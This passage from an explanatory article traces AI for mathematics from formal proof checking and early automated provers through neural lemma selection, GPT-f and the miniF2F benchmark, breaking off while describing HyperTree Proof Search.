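# AI for mathematics: the history of the field, its benchmarks and the problems it still faces

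## Formal proofs and automated proving before neural networks

AI for mathematics is the use of machine learning, in recent years mostly large language models, to prove theorems, translate mathematics into a form that a computer can check, and find new conjectures and examples. The field in its present form dates from about 2016, when researchers began training neural networks to help with proofs. Its vocabulary and much of its software come from some sixty years of earlier work on programs that search for proofs and programs that check them.

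### Informal and formal proofs

The proofs in mathematics journals are informal. Mathematicians write them for other mathematicians, leaving out routine steps and trusting the reader to fill them in. This usually works, but a gap can hide an assumption. In *Formal Proof* (2008), the mathematician Thomas Hales points to such an assumption in Euclid's first proposition, which constructs an equilateral triangle from two circles, each passing through the other's centre. Euclid assumes that the circles meet, but his axioms don't guarantee it.

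A formal proof leaves the reader nothing to fill in. Harrison (2008) defines it as a proof in a precise artificial language with a fixed set of steps, so that a mechanical process can verify each one. Spelling out every step makes proofs long. Bourbaki, a group of mathematicians who wrote a series of foundational textbooks, thought that nobody could write out real mathematics this way. By one calculation that Hales cites, writing the definition of the number 1 in Bourbaki's basic symbols takes over 4 trillion of them.

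Computers made formal proofs practical. A proof assistant is software in which people or programs write formal proofs and have them checked. The most important ones for later AI work are Lean, Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq), HOL Light and Metamath. The kernel is the part that accepts or rejects a proof, and its designers deliberately keep it small. HOL Light's kernel has ten rules of inference and three mathematical axioms, in fewer than 500 lines of code. Mistakes elsewhere in the system do little harm because every theorem must pass through the kernel.

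Writing proofs at the kernel's level of detail is tedious, so users write tactics. A tactic is a command that carries out one proof step, large or small, and replaces the current goal (the statement still to prove) with simpler goals. As Lean's textbook explains, tactics are instructions for building a proof, which the kernel then checks. Users also cite earlier results from a library, such as a standard inequality, instead of proving them again.

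Most mathematicians who use a proof assistant now use Lean. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), Leo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft. In 2017 Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl split off its mathematical library, Mathlib. The library has since grown to nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code from over 700 contributors.

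The kernel can check that a proof of a given formal statement is valid, but a person still has to judge whether that statement means what the mathematician intended. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) keep these two questions separate throughout *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of the field. The second question, statement matching, becomes a serious practical problem once machines write the statements too.

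### A small proof in Lean

A Lean tutorial, Lovett Software's *Addition World*, starts with about the smallest theorem that needs a real argument: 0 + *n* = *n* for every natural number *n*. The tutorial builds the natural numbers from zero and a successor function, `succ`, so that `succ n` means *n* + 1. Two facts about addition are already available. One is that *x* + 0 = *x*. The other, named `add_succ`, is that *x* + succ *y* = succ (*x* + *y*). Both concern what stands to the right of the plus sign. With zero on the left, neither settles the matter directly, and the fact that the order of addition makes no difference is not yet available (its proof depends on this theorem). The whole proof reads:

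```lean
theorem zero_add (n : MyNat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ n ih =>
    rw [add_succ]
    rw [ih]
```

After each tactic Lean displays what remains to prove:

| Tactic | Goals that remain |
|---|---|
| (start) | `0 + n = n` |
| `induction n` | `0 + zero = zero`, and `0 + succ n = succ n` given `ih : 0 + n = n` |
| `rfl` | `0 + succ n = succ n` given `ih` |
| `rw [add_succ]` | `succ (0 + n) = succ n` given `ih` |
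| `rw [ih]` | none |

The `induction` tactic splits the theorem into two cases. In the first, *n* is zero. In the second, the user assumes that the theorem holds for some *n* and must prove it for the next number. This assumption is named `ih`, for induction hypothesis. The `rfl` tactic closes a goal whose two sides are equal by definition, which proves the zero case. Then `rw`, short for rewrite, replaces the left side of a known equation with its right side wherever it occurs in the goal. The first rewrite moves `succ` to the outside, and the second uses the induction hypothesis to turn `0 + n` into `n`. Both sides are now the same, so Lean closes the goal automatically.

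The order of the two rewrites matters. The expression `0 + n` does not appear in the goal until `add_succ` has rewritten it, so using `rw [ih]` first fails with an error. *Interlude*, a chapter on induction in another Lean textbook, explains that a tactic either fails or turns a goal into zero or more new goals. A program can therefore try tactics and find out at once which ones run, but not which ones bring it closer to a proof.

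### Why blind search fails

Suppose each goal allows *b* possible steps and the shortest proof has *n* steps. A program with no way to judge which steps are good has *bⁿ* sequences to try. The times below assume a generous rate of a million sequences per second.

| Steps available at each goal (*b*) | Length of proof (*n*) | Sequences (*bⁿ*) | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 100,000 | a tenth of a second |
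| 10 | 10 | 10 billion | under 3 hours |
| 10 | 20 | 10²⁰ | about 3 million years |
| 300,000 | 3 | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ | about 850 years |
| 2 | 20 | about 1 million | one second |

Ten choices per goal is a low estimate. A rewrite can use any theorem in the library, and with a library the size of today's Mathlib, rewrites alone give the 300,000 choices in the fourth row, where even a three-step proof is out of reach. The count overstates the difficulty somewhat, because most library theorems do not fit a given goal and fail immediately, and different sequences often lead to the same proof state. These effects reduce *b*, but the number of sequences still grows exponentially with the length of the proof.

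One of two solutions is to shorten the proof by making each step do more. In an example on the Lean website, a single tactic, `grind`, proves that no integers *x* and *y* satisfy both 27 ≤ 11*x* + 13*y* ≤ 45 and −10 ≤ 7*x* − 9*y* ≤ 4. Proving this by hand would take a fair number of lines. Similar tactics exist for many routine tasks, but each handles only the kind of problem its author designed it for.

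The other way is to guess well. If a program could narrow ten choices at each step to the two most promising, without discarding the right one, the search for a 20-step proof would drop from three million years to a second, as the last row shows. Mathematicians plainly do something like this. For decades nobody knew how to get a program to do it in general, a gap that neural networks later filled.

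### Three different tasks

Jiang and colleagues distinguish proving a given statement from autoformalization, the use of AI to translate ordinary mathematics into formal language. Researchers want machines to do both, and a program can be good at one and useless at the other. Before AI could help, people did the translation themselves, and in 2008 Hales gave the standard estimate as one week of work per printed textbook page.

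The remaining task is to find statements or objects worth proving things about. In 1976, Douglas Lenat's program AM (Automated Mathematician) explored on its own and arrived at the concepts of addition, multiplication and prime numbers, as well as the fundamental theorem of arithmetic (every whole number above 1 factors into primes in exactly one way). Hales was wary of such results because a suggestive way of representing the problem can give the answer away. For example, a program told to delete conditions from the definition of a finite abelian group will immediately "discover" infinite groups. By 2008, other programs had produced over a thousand conjectures in graph theory, some of them open. These programs did not have to prove anything, which is partly why this work developed separately from theorem proving.

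### Programs that search for proofs, 1956–1996

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw completed the Logic Theorist in 1956. It searched for proofs in symbolic logic using heuristics, rules of thumb about which steps looked promising, and it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter two of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. One of its proofs was shorter than the book's. Newell and Simon soon predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years, but none did.

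A better search method came instead. In 1965 John Alan Robinson published the resolution principle, which uses a single rule. From "A or B" and "not A or C", it concludes "B or C". To prove a theorem, a program adds the theorem's negation to the axioms and applies the rule repeatedly until it reaches a contradiction. *Proofs, proofs, proofs, and proofs* (2010) notes that resolution made the search finitely branching, so the *b* used above became finite. A search that neglects no possibility will eventually find the contradiction if the theorem follows from the axioms, but it may run forever if the theorem does not.

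Resolution beat every earlier method, and according to *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (2013) it seemed for a while that some refined version might solve automated proving for all practical purposes. But a proof that resolution would eventually find could take too long to reach, because each conclusion joins the pool of statements to combine and so the number of possible next steps grows as the search goes on. In *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013), Hales quotes Gérard Huet and Christine Paulin-Mohring on the early 1970s, when the usual procedure was to type in a conjecture and wait for the computer to run out of memory. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019), a history of one family of proof assistants, describes resolution as complete in principle but often disappointing in practice.

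Later resolution-based provers such as E and Vampire became much better at discarding useless conclusions, and they came into regular use as aids to interactive proving. Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool, for instance, selects facts from the library that look relevant to a goal, sends them to external provers, and tries to reconstruct in Isabelle any proof they return. Selecting these facts is called premise selection, and it was the first part of the process to which researchers applied neural networks.

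The best-known success of the period was the Robbins conjecture. Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three laws suffice to define it: that *x* + *y* = *y* + *x*, that brackets in a sum make no difference, and one odd-looking equation,

n(n(*x* + *y*) + n(*x* + n(*y*))) = *x*,

where n means "not". Robbins could not settle it, and neither could Alfred Tarski and Tarski's students. On October 10, 1996 a program called EQP, written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, found a proof after a search of about eight days. McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, reports that a second program, simple enough for people to read in full, then checked a version of the proof step by step.

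Hales later described this as a solution without any human assistance, which seems slightly generous. EQP proved that every Robbins algebra contains elements *C* and *D* with n(*C* + *D*) = n(*C*). Steve Winker, guided by earlier computer searches, had shown by hand in the early 1980s that this was enough to make the algebra Boolean. So a person had picked the target, although by 1996 programs had also proved Winker's step automatically. A larger reservation, which Hales also raised, is that there were few other successes like it. Unlike most mathematics, the problem consisted of a few equations and needed no library of definitions, which made it unusually well suited to brute-force search.

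### Programs that check proofs, 1968–2014

Programs for checking proofs had a more modest aim than programs for finding them, and they got further. In 1968 Nicolaas de Bruijn designed Automath, the first program that could check general mathematical proofs, and it eventually verified a whole primer on the construction of the real numbers. Progress was slow until the 2000s. In 2004 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in Coq of the four-colour theorem, the result that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. The first proof, in 1976, had relied on a long computer calculation and drawn objections from philosophers. Gonthier carried out the computation inside Coq, so the proof assistant's kernel checked it along with the rest of the proof.

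The Kepler conjecture, a harder case, states that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved it in 1998, with 300 pages of text and about 40,000 lines of computer code. The referees ran a seminar on the proof and checked many individual claims, all of which held up. Then they gave up because they had, in an editor's words, "run out of energy to devote to the problem". The full proof appeared in 2006 without their complete certification.

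In 2003 Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. The team announced its completion on August 10, 2014. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015), the official account, has 22 authors and shows where the effort went.

Even stating the theorem took thought. The team took balls of radius 1 and formalized the claim that for every packing there is a constant *c* such that, for every *r* ≥ 1, a sphere of radius *r* contains the centres of at most

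π*r*³/√18 + *c r*²

balls. The first term corresponds to the density of the orange stack. The second allows for effects at the sphere's edge, which stop mattering as *r* grows. A reader has to work through this to be satisfied that it is Kepler's claim, and no kernel can do that for them.

The 1998 proof was also unsuitable for formalization as written. Hales wrote a new version, the "blueprint", which divided space differently, used shorter lemmas and stated every hypothesis explicitly. The team added an 84-page appendix of further detail and corrected hundreds of small errors. The most significant error found was in the original proof of a central estimate, and it was repairable. Because the team had formalized the blueprint, they were careful not to claim that they had verified the 1998 text.

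The hardest calculation, a set of nearly a thousand inequalities, took about 5,000 processor hours to verify, or seven months on a single processor. The human work took far longer. Hales estimates that the whole project required about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of proof scripts, or roughly 100 lines per person per working day.

By around 2015, proof checking was reliable. Bugs in kernels were rare, and Hales knew of only one proof in decades that anyone had retracted because of a fault in a proving program. Writing formal proofs was still laborious. At a week per page, the 100,000 pages that Hales once suggested as the core of mathematics would take one person about 2,000 years. Finding proofs automatically had progressed least. In 2008 Hales judged that, outside special classes of problem, automated provers could manage undergraduate homework, such as showing that a group is commutative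 if every element combined with itself gives the identity. He added that they were "not ready to take on the Riemann hypothesis". The Flyspeck team had mostly used automation to fill in small steps between the ones they wrote themselves.

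## Neural networks that choose lemmas and proof steps, 2016–2019

Classical provers reasoned reliably but were poor at selecting which facts and steps to try. From 2016, researchers trained neural networks to rank these options and left the deductions to the prover. A bad ranking could waste time but could not produce a proof of a false statement, because the prover still had to check that each step was valid.

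A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. During training, a program adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to known answers on a set of examples. Such examples are easy to get from finished proofs, where the lemmas that appear in a proof are labeled useful and the rest useless. These labels are imperfect, since an unused lemma might have led to a different proof.

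### Choosing lemmas: DeepMath

Researchers began with premise selection, the choice of library facts to give a prover. Other machine learning methods had been used for this before neural networks. Blaauwbroek, Cerna and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Guided Automated Reasoning*, trace learned premise selection to experiments reported in 2003, in which a simple statistical method linked the symbols in a conjecture to lemmas that had helped before. Later programs looked for proved theorems similar to the new one and suggested the lemmas used in their proofs. People had to choose by hand which features of a formula to compare.

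Alemi, Chollet and colleagues (2016), in *DeepMath*, replaced these features with networks that read formulas as strings of characters. It was the first large-scale use of deep learning in theorem proving. The method has three steps:

1. One network turns the conjecture into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Another network with the same design but its own weights does this for a candidate lemma.
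2. A further network takes both vectors and outputs the estimated probability that the lemma helps to prove the conjecture.
3. The program ranks all earlier facts in the library by this score and passes the top 16 to the classical prover E. If E fails, the program tries the top 32, then 64, and so on up to 1,024.

Encoding the statements takes most of the computation, but the program can encode each statement once and reuse the vector. However, it scores every lemma separately, so the ranking cannot reflect that two lemmas are useful only together.

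The character-level network also had a weakness, because a symbol's name reveals little about its meaning and 60% of the words in the data occurred fewer than ten times. An improved version therefore represented each defined symbol by the vector that the original network had computed for its definition.

The data came from Mizar, a proof assistant with one of the largest libraries of the time. Alemi and colleagues trained and tested only on the 32,524 of its 57,917 theorems that automated provers had already proved. On 2,742 held-out theorems, E proved 67.9% with the best neural ranking and 65.1% with the older resemblance method. The gap was wider when E received only 16 lemmas (30.5% against 24.6%). Training on useless lemmas that the network had wrongly ranked highly doubled the number of theorems E could prove from the top 16.

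A gain of under three points is modest. I would put more weight on how much the methods differed in which theorems they proved. Together they proved 80.9%. Two of the networks also led to proofs of 823 Mizar statements that no automated prover had proved before.

### Guiding the search inside E

Premise selection happens before the proof search begins, whereas *Deep Network Guided Proof Search* (Loos, Irving and colleagues, 2017) used a neural network inside the prover E to guide the search itself. Like other resolution-based provers, E negates the conjecture and searches for a contradiction. It keeps its statements, called clauses, in a processed set and an unprocessed set. At each step it picks an unprocessed clause, draws every conclusion that follows from combining it with the processed ones, and adds those conclusions to the unprocessed set. The order in which it picks clauses largely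 determines whether the search takes seconds or years.

The network's inputs are the negated conjecture and one unprocessed clause. Its output is the estimated probability that the clause will be part of the final proof:

*p* = σ(*g*(*v*₁, *v*₂)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the vectors for the clause and the negated conjecture, *g* is a small network that combines them into one number, and σ converts this number into a probability. E then picks the clause with the highest probability.

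The network was slow enough that E could carry out hundreds or thousands of ordinary steps in the time it took to score one clause. On a set of hard theorems, E proved 458 without the network and only 383 when the network took part throughout. Loos and colleagues got better results by alternating the network with E's usual rules for 20 minutes, then letting E run alone for 10 minutes.

With this schedule they tried 25,361 Mizar theorems that no automated prover had proved. The best network led to 1,101 proofs, against 674 for E's usual rules with the same premise selection. All their methods combined proved 1,866, or 7.36%. On held-out theorems that provers had already proved, the share proved rose only from 96.6% to 97.3%, but there was little room for improvement.

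More accurate networks did not always prove more theorems. One of the larger networks identified useful clauses with 81.5% accuracy, against 80.3% for a simpler one, but it proved fewer of the hard theorems (997 against 1,101) because it was slower. *ENIGMA* (2017), which appeared in the same month, used less computation by scoring clauses from simple features such as chains of three symbols. *Hammering Mizar by Learning Clause Guidance* (Jakubův and Urban, 2019) used this approach to make one of E's search strategies 70% stronger in real time, a measure that includes the time spent scoring clauses. Research on neural clause selection continues, for instance in *Teaching Vampire New Tricks* (2026).

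### Reinforcement learning for connection proving

The networks above learned from finished proofs. *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues, 2018) presented rlCoP, a prover that learned from its own attempts, including failed ones.

A connection prover builds a tree. A branch closes when it contains both a statement and its negation. To extend a branch, the prover attaches a clause that contradicts the statement at its tip, and the rest of that clause may open several new branches. The proof is complete when every branch has closed. A wrong step can force the prover to backtrack, and *Prolog Technology Reinforcement Learning Prover* (2020) compares this to the game of Go, where programs had recently beaten the best human players.

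Like those programs, rlCoP uses Monte Carlo tree search. It makes 2,000 trial explorations before it commits to a step. During these it repeatedly chooses the step with the highest value of

*w*/*n* + *c p* √(ln *N* / *n*),

where *n* is the number of times it has tried the step, *w* is the total reward from those tries, *N* is the number of visits to the current position, *p* is a learned estimate of how promising the step is, and *c* is a constant. The first term favours steps that have gone well. The second favours steps that look promising or that the prover has rarely tried. Another learned model estimates the chance that a partial proof can be completed, and this supplies the rewards. After each round of attempts, the researchers retrained both models on the records of the searches.

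Both models were sets of decision trees, not neural networks, and used hand-made features such as the number of open goals. Kaliszyk and colleagues had briefly tried neural networks and found them slower and not significantly better. A successor called graphCoP used a neural network, according to *The Role of Entropy in Guiding a Connection Prover* (2021).

The test set was 3,252 held-out Mizar problems. Before any learning, rlCoP solved 804 of them, and after five rounds it solved 1,624, or 49.9%. Five more rounds brought no further gain. A standard connection prover solved 1,143 with the same limit of 200,000 inferences. rlCoP made inferences at only a quarter of the speed, so the equal limit gave it more time. The extra time doesn't explain its advantage, because the standard prover solved only 43% of the full set of problems even with 4 million inferences, which would take roughly five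 times as long as an rlCoP run.

### Choosing tactics: HOList and CoqGym

A program that chooses tactics has a shorter proof to find than E or rlCoP, which work with small logical steps. *TacticToe* (Gauthier, Kaliszyk and colleagues, 2018) chose tactics for the proof assistant HOL4 without using neural networks. It looked up tactics that people had used on similar goals and explored them with tree search. It proved 66.4% of the theorems in HOL4's standard library within a minute each, while E proved 34.5%.

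Bansal, Loos and colleagues (2019), in *HOList*, trained a neural network to choose tactics and their arguments in HOL Light. Its input is the goal as a string of symbols, without the hypotheses. One output ranks 41 tactics, and another scores every available theorem as a possible argument, such as the equation a rewriting tactic should use. The program tries the best-ranked combinations, HOL Light returns the new goals, and the process repeats.

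The network picked the same tactic as the human proof only about 40% of the time, but the search could recover from some wrong guesses. Trained on human proofs, the best version proved 32.7% of 3,225 held-out theorems. Bansal and colleagues then added the proofs the system had found for its training theorems to the training data, retrained the network and searched again, and the score rose to 38.9%. This procedure, expert iteration, became standard in later systems.

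*Learning to Prove Theorems via Interacting with Proof Assistants* (Yang and Deng, 2019) introduced CoqGym, a dataset of about 71,000 human-written proofs from 123 Coq projects. Its network, ASTactic, takes as input the goal, the local hypotheses and up to ten other facts, although on average more than 10,000 were available at each step. ASTactic then builds a tactic according to a grammar, first choosing the kind of tactic and then filling in the arguments, so it can produce combinations that never occurred in training.

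ASTactic proved 12.2% of the held-out theorems. Coq's simple built-in tactics proved at most 4.9%, but a tool that sends goals to four external provers proved 24.8%. Combining that tool with ASTactic raised the share to 30.0%, so the network proved some theorems that the external provers missed. The proofs it found were mostly short, averaging 6.0 steps, while the human proofs of the test theorems averaged 12.5.

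### Datasets and incomparable scores

Early datasets often tested prediction instead of proving. For *HolStep*, Kaliszyk, Chollet and Szegedy (2017) extracted about 2.2 million intermediate statements from 11,400 HOL Light proofs. Half were necessary for the final proof, and a model had to identify which. The best networks reached 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, but they did no better when they also received the theorem being proved. They had apparently learned what useful statements tend to look like rather than what a particular proof needed.

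Bansal and colleagues objected that nobody knew how a score on HolStep related to success in proving theorems. Their concern seems justified, given the slower but more accurate network in E. HOList and CoqGym count completed proofs instead, as *DeepMath* had done. *GamePad* (2018) had earlier provided a way to train models in Coq, but its data, taken from a large formal proof in group theory, included only 1,602 theorems and lemmas.

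Counting proofs did not make the results comparable:

| Work | Library | Test theorems | Proved | Limit per theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alemi and colleagues | Mizar | 2,742, all proved earlier by automated provers | 67.9% | up to seven attempts of 2 minutes |
| Loos and colleagues | Mizar | 25,361, none proved earlier by automated provers | 7.4%, all methods combined | 30 minutes per attempt |
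| Kaliszyk and colleagues | Mizar | 3,252, all proved earlier by automated provers | 49.9% | 200,000 inferences |
| Gauthier and colleagues | HOL4 | 7,164 from the standard library | 66.4% | 1 minute |
| Bansal and colleagues | HOL Light | 3,225, chosen at random from one part of the library | 38.9% | 5 minutes |
| Yang and Deng | Coq | 13,137, from projects not used in training | 12.2% | 10 minutes and 300 tactics |

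The table is very weak evidence of which method was best, because scores also depend on the test theorems, the time limit and the proof assistant. E with its usual rules proved 96.6% of one set of Mizar theorems but only about a third of HOL4's library. In Yang and Deng's experiment, increasing the external provers' time limit from 20 seconds to 10 minutes raised their score from 17.8% to 24.8%. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) add in *A Survey on Deep Learning for Theorem Proving* that the automation built into a proof assistant often makes more difference than the neural network.

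### What held these systems back

Human-written proofs were scarce. Even in 2024, Li and colleagues counted only about 250,000 proofs in Isabelle's main archive and 140,000 in Mathlib, too few to train the largest models. Yang and Deng cut their human-written proofs into over 400,000 shorter ones, but did not train ASTactic on them because they contained no new tactics. *Learning to Prove Theorems by Learning to Generate Theorems* (2020) trained a network to combine known theorems into new ones, complete with proofs. Expert iteration also produces new proofs, but only of theorems the system can already prove. The training runs in HOList together proved 58% of the training theorems, and the other 42% provided no new proofs to learn from.

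The theorems were mostly routine. One example given by Kaliszyk and colleagues, which the standard connection prover could not solve, is that a union of upper sets is an upper set. (An upper set contains everything that lies above any of its members in some ordering.) A student could prove this in a few lines. Even the hard theorems in the E experiments already had human proofs in Mizar. In Quanta Magazine's 2020 article *How Close Are Computers to Automating Mathematical Reasoning?*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that computers "have never solved a hard problem on their own". This was a fair description of the neural systems, though it overlooked the Robbins conjecture.

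Perhaps the most basic limit was that a system that ranks existing options cannot supply a missing one. For example, a standard proof that some prime is larger than *n* uses the number *n*! + 1, which does not appear in the goal. HOList did not support tactics that take such an expression as an argument, and ASTactic could fill in only existing names and a few small integers. Neither could propose an intermediate lemma of its own. Geometry has the same difficulty, because purely symbolic deduction cannot introduce the extra points that many proofs need (Ju and Dong, *AI for Mathematics*, 2026).

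*Holophrasm* (Whalen, 2016) was an early exception. It used a network that generates sequences of symbols to propose proof steps in Metamath, but the theorems it proved were mostly very simple. Generating steps as text became practical only with language models.

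## Language models that write formal proofs, 2020–2023

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, estimating at each point how likely every possible token is to come next. In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) trained one to write proof steps for Metamath. Their system, GPT-f, takes a goal as input and writes the next step as text instead of choosing it from a list, so a step can contain an expression that appears in neither the goal nor the library.

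One example is the goal 3 + 2 = 5 in Metamath, which has no high-level tactics. Each proof step applies an earlier theorem and states what to substitute for its variables. One such theorem is that if *A* = *B* and *B* = *C*, then *A* = *C*. Matching it to the goal sets *A* to 3 + 2 and *C* to 5 but doesn't determine *B*, so the model has to generate an expression for it, such as 4 + 1. This leaves two goals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5, and the second is the definition of 5.

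When a model writes steps freely, it has infinitely many to choose from, and many of those it writes are useless or invalid.

### How GPT-f searches for a proof

GPT-f relies on a checker to remove the invalid steps and on a search to cope with the useless ones:

1. The model samples 32 steps for an open goal. Steps it considers likely come up more often.
2. The program removes duplicates and runs the rest in a Metamath checker, which rejects any step that doesn't apply.
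3. Each valid step produces new goals (or none, if it finishes that part of the proof), and these go into a queue.
4. The program takes the goal with the best score from the queue and starts again, up to 128 times per attempt.

A goal's score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the steps leading to it. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the program always continues from the goal whose whole path has the highest probability under the model.

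Suppose the model finds two valid first steps, A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.2. The best next step has probability 0.1 after A and 0.4 after B. For simplicity, each step leaves one goal.

| Action | Goals then in the queue, with path probability |
|---|---|
| Expand the original goal | A: 0.5; B: 0.2 |
| Expand A | B: 0.2; A then next step: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| Expand B | B then next step: 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08; A then next step: 0.05 |

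The program now continues along B because 0.08 is greater than 0.05 (in natural logarithms, −2.53 against −3.00), whereas one that committed to the most likely first step would have stayed on A. According to *Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024), most later provers that search step by step use this program's approach.

Every further step lowers the score, so the search tends to try many short paths before it follows a long one. A step can also score well because it is typical of human proofs, yet lead nowhere. Polu and Sutskever therefore trained the model to estimate whether a goal can be proved, using goals from its own earlier searches as examples. After two rounds of this training, the share of validation theorems it proved rose from 42.6% to 47.2%. Retraining on the new proofs without the estimates gave 43.2%.

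With more search and 32 attempts per theorem, GPT-f proved 56.2% of about 1,000 held-out Metamath theorems, up from the previous best of 21.2%. A good part of the improvement came from training on ordinary text first. In the standard test, a model trained only on formal proofs proved 31.6% of the theorems. Models of the same size proved 39.6% when first trained on general web pages and 42.6% when also trained on mathematics and code. Metamath's maintainers accepted 23 of GPT-f's proofs into their library because they were shorter than the existing ones. Polu and Sutskever knew of no earlier deep learning system whose proofs a formal mathematics community had adopted.

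### More training data from the same proofs

Human-written formal proofs were still scarce. *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (Han, Rute and colleagues, 2021) introduced PACT, a method for extracting more training data from existing proofs. When Lean runs a tactic proof, it builds a proof term, the complete low-level proof that the kernel checks. This term includes many details that the tactics leave implicit. PACT uses parts of proof terms to create nine extra training tasks, such as naming the next lemma to apply, filling in a missing part of a proof, and guessing a theorem's name in the library.

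A model trained only on human tactics began to overfit (roughly, to memorize its examples) after 1 billion tokens and proved 32.2% of 3,071 held-out Mathlib theorems. With the extra tasks mixed in, the model could train for 71 billion tokens and proved 48.4%. Preventing overfitting can't explain the whole gain, because a standard technique for preventing it raised the score only to 33.6%.

The held-out theorems came from the same version of the library as the training data, and many closely resembled theorems in that data. Han and colleagues therefore also tested the model on 2,807 theorems that contributors added to Mathlib in the five weeks after that version. The model proved 37.1% of them. Some were trivial, since a single tactic that closes goals true by definition proved 11.6% of the new theorems.

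### miniF2F and pass@k

Scores from different libraries were still not comparable. Zheng, Han and Polu (2021) created *MiniF2F*, a benchmark that states the same problems in several formal languages. It has 488 problems, half for tuning a system (validation) and half for testing it. School competitions supplied 160 of them, including 40 from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Another 260 come from MATH, a collection of exercises with worked solutions, and the team wrote or selected the other 68. The first version covered Lean and Metamath fully and Isabelle and HOL Light in part.

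A system solves a problem if the proof assistant accepts its proof of the given formal statement. The usual measure is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Researchers could make exactly *k* attempts and count, but the result would depend heavily on luck. A better way is to make a larger number of attempts, *n*, count the successes, *c*, and calculate

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

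Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* of the *n* attempts, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick only failures. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random selection of *k* attempts contains no success. With *n* = 100 and *c* = 5:

| Attempts counted (*k*) | Chance that all fail | pass@*k* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 10 | 58.4% | 41.6% (about 42%) |
| 64 | 0.5% | 99.5% |

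The same system on the same problem scores 5%, 42% or 99.5%, depending only on *k*. A benchmark score, which averages over all problems, rises more slowly because the system fails on some problems however many attempts it gets. The effect is still large. GPT-f's score on Metamath validation theorems rose from 42.9% with two attempts to 56.5% with 32.

Even scores with the same *k* may involve different amounts of computation. In the first miniF2F tests, each GPT-f attempt was a search with up to 128 expansions of 16 tactics each, or about 2,000 tactics in total. A system that writes a whole proof at once generates just one proof per attempt.

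In Lean, GPT-f with PACT training scored 24.6% on the test half at pass@1 and 29.2% at pass@8. A program that used no learning and tried a fixed list of tactics scored 18.0%. In Metamath, GPT-f scored 1.3% at pass@1 with the same amount of search. Zheng and colleagues attributed the gap between Lean and Metamath mainly to Lean's powerful tactics.

One of their examples is the statement that *ab* ≤ 1 whenever *a*² + *b*² = 2. Lean's tactic for nonlinear inequalities, `nlinarith`, can't prove this unaided. GPT-f proved it by calling the tactic with three hints, that *a*², *b*² and (*a* − *b*)² are never negative. The third hint is the important one, because expanding (*a* − *b*)² ≥ 0 gives 2*ab* ≤ *a*² + *b*² = 2. The tactic did the algebra, which the model would have had to write out itself in Metamath.

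### Expert iteration with a curriculum

In HOList, expert iteration gave the system nothing to learn from when it couldn't yet prove a theorem. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) tried to get around this by supplying statements of graded difficulty, without proofs. The model proves some of the easy ones, trains on those proofs, and can then hopefully prove slightly harder ones.

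They tested the idea on 5,600 inequalities that a program generated by combining well-known ones up to six levels deep. Repeated search without retraining proved none of the 800 deepest inequalities. With retraining between rounds, the system proved six of them. This is a small number, but it shows that training on easier proofs can produce harder proofs that more attempts alone did not.

To prepare for miniF2F, the team also wrote formal versions of 327 exercises, mostly from textbooks for competition students. Training on Mathlib, the inequalities and these exercises raised the score on the miniF2F test half from 25.9% to 29.6% at pass@1, and from 33.6% to 36.6% at pass@64. The full process took the equivalent of about 2,000 days on one high-end GPU, which is a lot for a gain of three to four points. Eight rounds of training on Mathlib statements alone produced a larger gain on Mathlib's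 validation theorems, raising pass@1 from 56.3% to 62.6%.

Polu and colleagues thought the main weakness was that their models could rarely chain more than two or three non-trivial steps of reasoning. Expert iteration has remained useful. In *FormalML* (2025), a benchmark of intermediate goals from machine learning theory, a single round substantially improved DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2, both much stronger provers than Polu and colleagues' models.

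### HyperTree Proof Search

A proof has to close every goal that a tactic leaves. GPT-f's search expands goals one at a time and may spend a lot of effort on one goal while another from the same tactic is hopeless. Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, adapted Monte Carlo tree search, which rlCoP had used for connection proving, so that it works on whole partial proofs. It repeats three steps:

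1. **Select.** Starting from the theorem, the program picks a promising tactic for every goal it reaches, until only solved or unexplored goals remain. Closing all the unexplored ones would complete the proof.
2. **Expand.** The language model writes tactics for each unexplored goal, and the proof assistant runs them.
3. **Back-propagate.** The program gives a solved goal the value 1 and a hopeless one 0. For the others, a trained model estimates the chance of finding a proof. The program then multiplies the values of the goals that each tactic leaves and passes the result up to the original theorem.

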